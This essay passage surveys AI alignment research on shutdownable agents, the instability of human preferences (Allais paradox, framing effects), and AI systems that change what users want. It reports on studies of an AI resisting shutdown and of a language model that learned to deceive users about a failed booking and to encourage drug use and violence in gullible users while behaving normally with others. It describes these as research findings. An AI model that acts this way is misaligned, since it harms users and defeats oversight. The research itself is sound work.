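*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the training method on simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. Each round lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that extended it to eight. The agents received less reward for coins when they repeated a length they had chosen often, and they could not tell one round from another. Their best policy was therefore to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as they could.

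After training, these agents pressed the button about half the time, while agents with an ordinary reward pressed it almost always. The first group scored 0.99 and the second 0.20 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1 in this grid. They collected 90% and 94%, respectively, of the coin value available for the lengths they chose. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since achieved near-optimal results on both measures with deep reinforcement learning, again in grid worlds.

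These results show that training can produce the gap. They are weaker evidence about neutrality, because Thornley and colleagues used grids in which the button always worked, so their agents never had to decide whether to give something up for a better chance of staying on.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which the machine first compares two actions by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers its task only if they tie. This strict priority gives up continuity, since no amount of useful work can outweigh disobedience. A large fixed bonus for obedience would not be enough, because with enough tasks to finish, the machine could gain more than the bonus by disobeying.

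Such a priority works only if the machine recognises what counts as disobedience. Thornley points out that avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance but avoiding it by satisfying the user is not, and that telling these apart requires knowing a lot about what people prefer.

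## Do people have such preferences, and should an AI serve them?

Russell's definition assumes that people have a ranking of lotteries, possibly with gaps, for a machine to learn. Economists have tested this assumption since the 1950s by asking people to choose between gambles, usually for money. Many people's answers violate the axioms, and some change with the wording of the question. Critics of the definition conclude that machines should serve something other than preferences.

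### Choices that no utility function fits

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to the independence axiom. It consists of two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first and the chance of 500 million in the second.

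No utility function fits both answers. Let winning nothing have utility 0, winning 500 million have utility 1, and winning 100 million have utility x. Preferring the certain 100 million in the first choice means x is greater than 0.10 + 0.89x, so 0.11x is greater than 0.10. Preferring the chance of 500 million in the second choice means 0.11x is less than 0.10.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) uses an imagined draw from 100 numbered tickets to show where independence fails. The table gives the prizes in millions of francs.

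| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 500 | 0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by independence they should make no difference. On tickets 1 to 11, each option pays the same in the second choice as in the first. So someone who takes the safer option in one choice should also take it in the other.

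In a simpler version, people choose first between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with each chance of winning divided by four. If 4,000 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, taking the certain 3,000 implies its utility is above 0.8, but taking the 20% chance of 4,000 implies it is below 0.8. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect.

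*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that these answers satisfy independence if utility also depends on what the person would have got from the other option. Suppose 4,000 is worth 1, 3,000 is worth 0.75, and getting nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 is worth −0.5 because of the regret. The 80% gamble is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the certain 3,000 is better. The second choice has no certain prize to regret turning down. If getting nothing is worth 0 there, the 20% chance of 4,000 is better, because it is worth 0.2 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 0.19.

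This reply fits Russell's definition, because a complete future includes any regret the person feels. But as with histories in general, a detailed enough description of the outcomes can make any choice consistent. The reply is convincing only if the person minds the regret enough to explain the choice.

### How often people choose this way

*Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, a Japanese study of 1,199 people, found that 49% gave Allais's pattern of answers, 6% made the opposite switch, and the rest answered consistently. If the switches had been only careless mistakes, made equally often on both questions, the two kinds would have been about equally common.

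Other studies have found the pattern much less often. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, analysed 81 experiments and called the paradox a fragile finding. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports that only 16% of people's answers showed it in the experiments that paid real money. The paradox was more likely when the prizes were large and hypothetical. That matters here because choices between complete futures have enormous stakes and can only be hypothetical.

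Random variation in people's choices can also produce the common-ratio effect. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the certain 3,000, but moods and slips lead 30% of people to take the gamble. In the second choice, the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, so the same random variation changes more choices. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 45% now take the riskier option. If each person's two choices vary independently, about 31% of people switch from safer to riskier and 17% switch the other way, although nobody's underlying preferences violate the independence axiom.

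But variation of this kind can't turn a majority for the safer option into a majority for the riskier one. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter test that counts only reversals of the majority. The paper applies this test to 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, gathered in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025). By the usual standard, 78% of the designs gave results consistent with the effect, but on the stricter test 41% showed the effect and 7% showed the reverse.

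Echenique and Tserenjigmid also applied their test to a 2024 experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues, where the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases. They suggest that earlier researchers mostly used amounts and probabilities that tend to produce the effect. Violations of independence therefore seem to be real but concentrated in certain kinds of choice. A machine using a utility function could predict many choices well and still make wrong predictions when one option is certain and the stakes are high.

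### Answers that depend on the question

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a problem that is more damaging to the idea of a ranking. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* describes two versions of it. In both, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In the first version, program A will save 200 people, while program B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. In the second, 400 people will die under program C, while program D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people choose D, although C has the same results as A, and D the same as B.

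Allais's choices violate one axiom about how a person ranks different lotteries. In the disease problem, the lotteries are the same and only the words differ, so no ranking of lotteries fits the answers. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* recently repeated a related problem by Tversky and Kahneman and found that 84% of people avoided the risk when they stood to gain, but only 56% when they stood to lose.

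Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence. Which option people prefer can depend on whether they choose between the options, rate them or put a price on them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. An AI that asks someone to compare two futures may therefore help create the preference it records.

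The same person may also answer the same question differently on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Answers changed least when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts conflicted.

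People could still have some stable preferences despite these findings. Hardly any change of wording would lead someone to prefer a future of famine to one of plenty. But most people have never thought about trade-offs between distant futures, such as longer lives against more varied cultures, and their answers are likely to depend on how the AI words the question.

### Serving a corrected ranking

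Defenders of expected utility can reply that a machine should serve the preferences a person would have after correcting her mistakes. Leonard Savage gave Allais's pattern of answers when Allais questioned him. He later laid the gambles out as numbered tickets, decided that his second answer was a mistake, and changed it to the 11% chance of the smaller prize.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea. They argue that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them, so developers should train AI on explicit principles instead of observed behaviour. But the axioms require only that Savage's answers be consistent with each other. He could equally have kept his second answer and given up the certain money. If getting nothing is worth zero, his correction implies that 100 million is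 worth more than 10/11 as much to him as 500 million, while the alternative implies that it is worth less. Allais thought that neither answer needed correcting, because he considered it reasonable to value certainty.

Another approach asks what a person would want if she had more information and had thought more carefully. This works well for a patient who wants a treatment only because she overestimates its chance of success. It is harder when the information might change what the person cares about. For example, reading a thousand accounts of parenthood might persuade her to have children or put her off, depending on which accounts she read first.

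*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that every such correction relies on ideas from outside the theory of preference. Some economists exclude choices influenced by addiction, and others remove the effects of known biases. We can't determine from a preference ordering what counts as full information or which influences distort a choice, so we have to decide on other grounds.

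The most ambitious proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. A machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal leaves room for moral progress because it doesn't treat present opinions as final. But the result may depend on how the machine does the extrapolation, and nobody could check it by becoming the idealised people it describes. The proposal also gives little guidance for cases where the extrapolated wishes disagree.

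### Which self to serve

Even well-informed preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant should probably order it if she has learned that her health problem was a false alarm, but if she is just hungry, it has more reason to follow her earlier instruction.

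In other cases, neither set of preferences is better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions people who deliberately take up a new way of life and people who adapt to an oppressive one by learning to want less. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and future selves' values. Someone has to set the weights, as with Ann and Ben. A new difficulty is that the machine's actions help determine which future selves will exist, so it could raise the weighted total by turning her into someone who is easy to satisfy.

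Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, study this incentive with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary model of this kind has a state of the world s and a fixed reward function. Theirs adds the person's state of mind θ, which determines how she evaluates the machine's actions. After each action a, the world and the person both change, with probabilities given by

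T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

In one example, a recommendation system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates exposure at −100 now, but would rate it at 100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Exposing him at three successive steps gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. The system will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he would have objected at the start.

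Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the machine can earn a higher average rating after the change than it ever could before, then over a long enough period it gains by causing the change, because any loss along the way happens only once while the higher ratings continue.

They compared eight possible goals for the machine and found a problem with each.

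| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The machine may gain by changing her |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | She may be unable to outgrow her old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that course |
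| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the machine may not alter how she changes | The machine may have to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next moment only | The machine may still manipulate her for a quick gain |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every self she could become must find the machine at least as good as no machine | The machine may have to do nothing |

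A short-sighted machine, for example, can still promote clickbait, which raises engagement now and damages trust later. Judging by the person's initial preferences can go wrong too. If Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate being one, a machine that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition among the privileged rewards, and note that even a machine pursuing the right preferences might lead a person to stop holding them.

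The model's reward functions score what the machine does, but they can't directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this, but a ranking of complete futures already allows it, because each future includes the person's changes of mind. Bob can now rank a future in which a machine makes him a contented conspiracy theorist below one in which it leaves him alone. His present ranking of complete futures is therefore a safer target than the sum of his satisfaction at each moment.

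But if the machine always follows that ranking, Bob can't change its goal by changing his mind, unless his present ranking allows for it. He might want the machine to follow preferences he reaches through learning and reflection, but not ones the machine pressed on him. Few people have worked out in advance which changes they would accept.

### Machines that influence people

Experiments have confirmed that training can reward manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when a user's background suggested they were gullible and would reward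 this. Even when only 2% of users were gullible in this way, it learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training helped little, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users were also language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such an incentive, but not how common the problem is. The model also mostly learned to win approval without changing what users fundamentally valued.

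There is evidence that language models can change real people's minds, sometimes for the better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Bob's case is the reverse. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in such an example can make the influence seem good without changing the mathematics. The preferences before and after therefore don't determine whether the influence was legitimate.

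Tomašev and colleagues also model an assistant that holds people back without intending to. A user has values V, the assistant has an estimate of them M, and E stands for the values that would best suit current conditions. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, then at each step

- V changes by α(M − V) + w(E − V),
- M changes by λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the user towards its estimate of her values with strength α, experience pulls her towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If E moves steadily by v per step, these equations imply that her values eventually trail it by v(1 + α/λ)/w. If w is 0.1, she is 10 steps behind without the assistant's influence. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, she is 50 steps behind, because the assistant keeps pulling her back towards an outdated estimate. The model also assumes that people use an assistant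 more when it agrees with them, so they may keep trusting one that shares their outdated values.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change. This conclusion depends on the assumption that some set of values suits the conditions best. Someone who refuses to adapt to a cruel society is not making a mistake, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance is sometimes a moral duty.

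Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should both satisfy preferences and govern how they change. The changes should be coherent, well informed and endorsed by the person on reflection, and the machine's influence should be limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, uses a similar standard. It treats confident moral verdicts as a warning sign when an assistant gives them instead of helping users clarify their own values. These standards need a basis outside the person's preferences at any one moment, because they judge how those preferences change.

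### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable. People form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health. Their preferences are evidence of those values, but a preference ranking doesn't record the reasons and values that produced it.

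Suppose two women turn down a better job in another city, one because she wants to care for her father and the other because she is afraid of change. The first may want the job if her father recovers, while the second may need encouragement to try something new. They ranked the two jobs the same way, but a good assistant would treat the two women differently.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where she can, and finally decides. The weighing may be incomplete. For example, someone deciding whether to emigrate may be unable to weigh political freedom against material security.

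Edelman and colleagues develop this into what they call thick models of value, which represent what people care about, why they care about it, and how their values support one another. They argue that a bare ranking doesn't distinguish an addiction from a considered commitment. It also makes the abolition of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste, because it leaves out why the change was an improvement. When people disagree about free speech, a ranking shows only whether each person puts it above or below protection from harmful speech. A model that included their reasons could help them find a compromise.

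Edelman and colleagues also object to written lists of principles, which several AI companies use, because words such as "fairness" can mean almost anything without an account of how the values work. With a thick model, an assistant might discover that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life. They admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

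The objection about reasons is weaker against a ranking of complete futures than against a list of choices. The two women's full rankings would differ, because they would disagree about futures in which the father recovers. But a machine will learn only a tiny part of such a ranking directly, and it needs people's reasons to infer the rest. Edelman and colleagues add that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so even choosing useful questions requires some idea of what people value.

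### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant does. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to her, and lets her values grow without manipulating her. It also respects other people. If an angry user asks for help hurting someone, it might try to calm him down, and might refuse.

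They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not which answer they would personally enjoy, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

The people a system affects should agree on its standards. In a related argument, the philosopher Iason Gabriel says the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to discover the true morality. He considers three fair ways of looking for these principles. One starts from values that different cultures already share, such as human rights. Another asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The third combines people's views through voting or a similar procedure.

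Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think agreement on norms is more realistic than maximising everyone's combined preferences. Agreement doesn't require a common scale for utilities, and companies and governments have little incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially. If people can't agree, each group can often run its own system, as long as the systems do little harm to outsiders. Where they could do serious harm, people have strong reasons to agree at least on minimum safety standards. Developers could also follow the rules people would agree to if they negotiated, though someone has to judge what those rules would be.

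This approach could protect 49 people whom a majority of 51 wants to harm, because the 49 could reasonably reject any rule that allowed the harm. However, this depends on who takes part and what counts as reasonable. Many societies have had stable norms that oppressed people who had no say in them.

### How far each side answers the other

Russell replies that critics misunderstand the word "value". In the passage that Gardels quotes, Russell says he uses it in a technical sense to mean the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and that "preferences" is a clearer term because it sounds less like a claim about morality. If someone cares about justice, keeping promises or the rights of strangers, these concerns are part of her ranking of futures. The machine doesn't need a moral theory of its own if it can predict that ranking well enough. Russell adds that the survival of the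 human race isn't a moral dilemma, so a machine could resolve most real dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe.

This answers the charge that preferences are selfish or trivial. It also allows a machine to learn from people's reasons, so Russell could accept thick models as a way of predicting the ranking. But it leaves open which version of the ranking the machine should serve when a person's answers change with the wording of the question, or after the machine has influenced her. Russell also gives no weight to preferences based on malice, envy or pride, and that rule is itself a norm about which preferences should count.

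The rival targets also need a rule for choices under risk. Suppose the norms for a medical assistant are to help the patient, avoid serious harm and respect her decisions. An operation has a 95% chance of ending her chronic pain and a 5% chance of disabling her. Helping her and avoiding harm now conflict, and the norms don't specify how to weigh one against the other. If the assistant leaves the decision to her, it relies on her ranking of the two lotteries, having the operation and not having it. If she is unconscious, it has to estimate that ranking or apply someone else's view of how much risk is acceptable. The assistant can't act without some rule, though the rule need not be to maximize expected utility.

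Norms don't remove the incentive to manipulate people either. Developers would have to train an assistant on human judgements of whether it had behaved well, and it could learn to make bad behaviour look good. Williams and colleagues expect any kind of feedback to be at least partly gameable. Developers can test whether an assistant follows a norm against manipulation, but training it to pass the test may only make it better at hiding manipulation.

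Norms are most useful in roles that people know well, such as driving a car or assisting a patient, because long experience has shown what goes wrong. Nobody has experience of a machine that chooses among complete futures for everyone, so there are no tested norms for that role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not create such a role, and propose many AI systems with limited roles instead of one that optimises the whole future.
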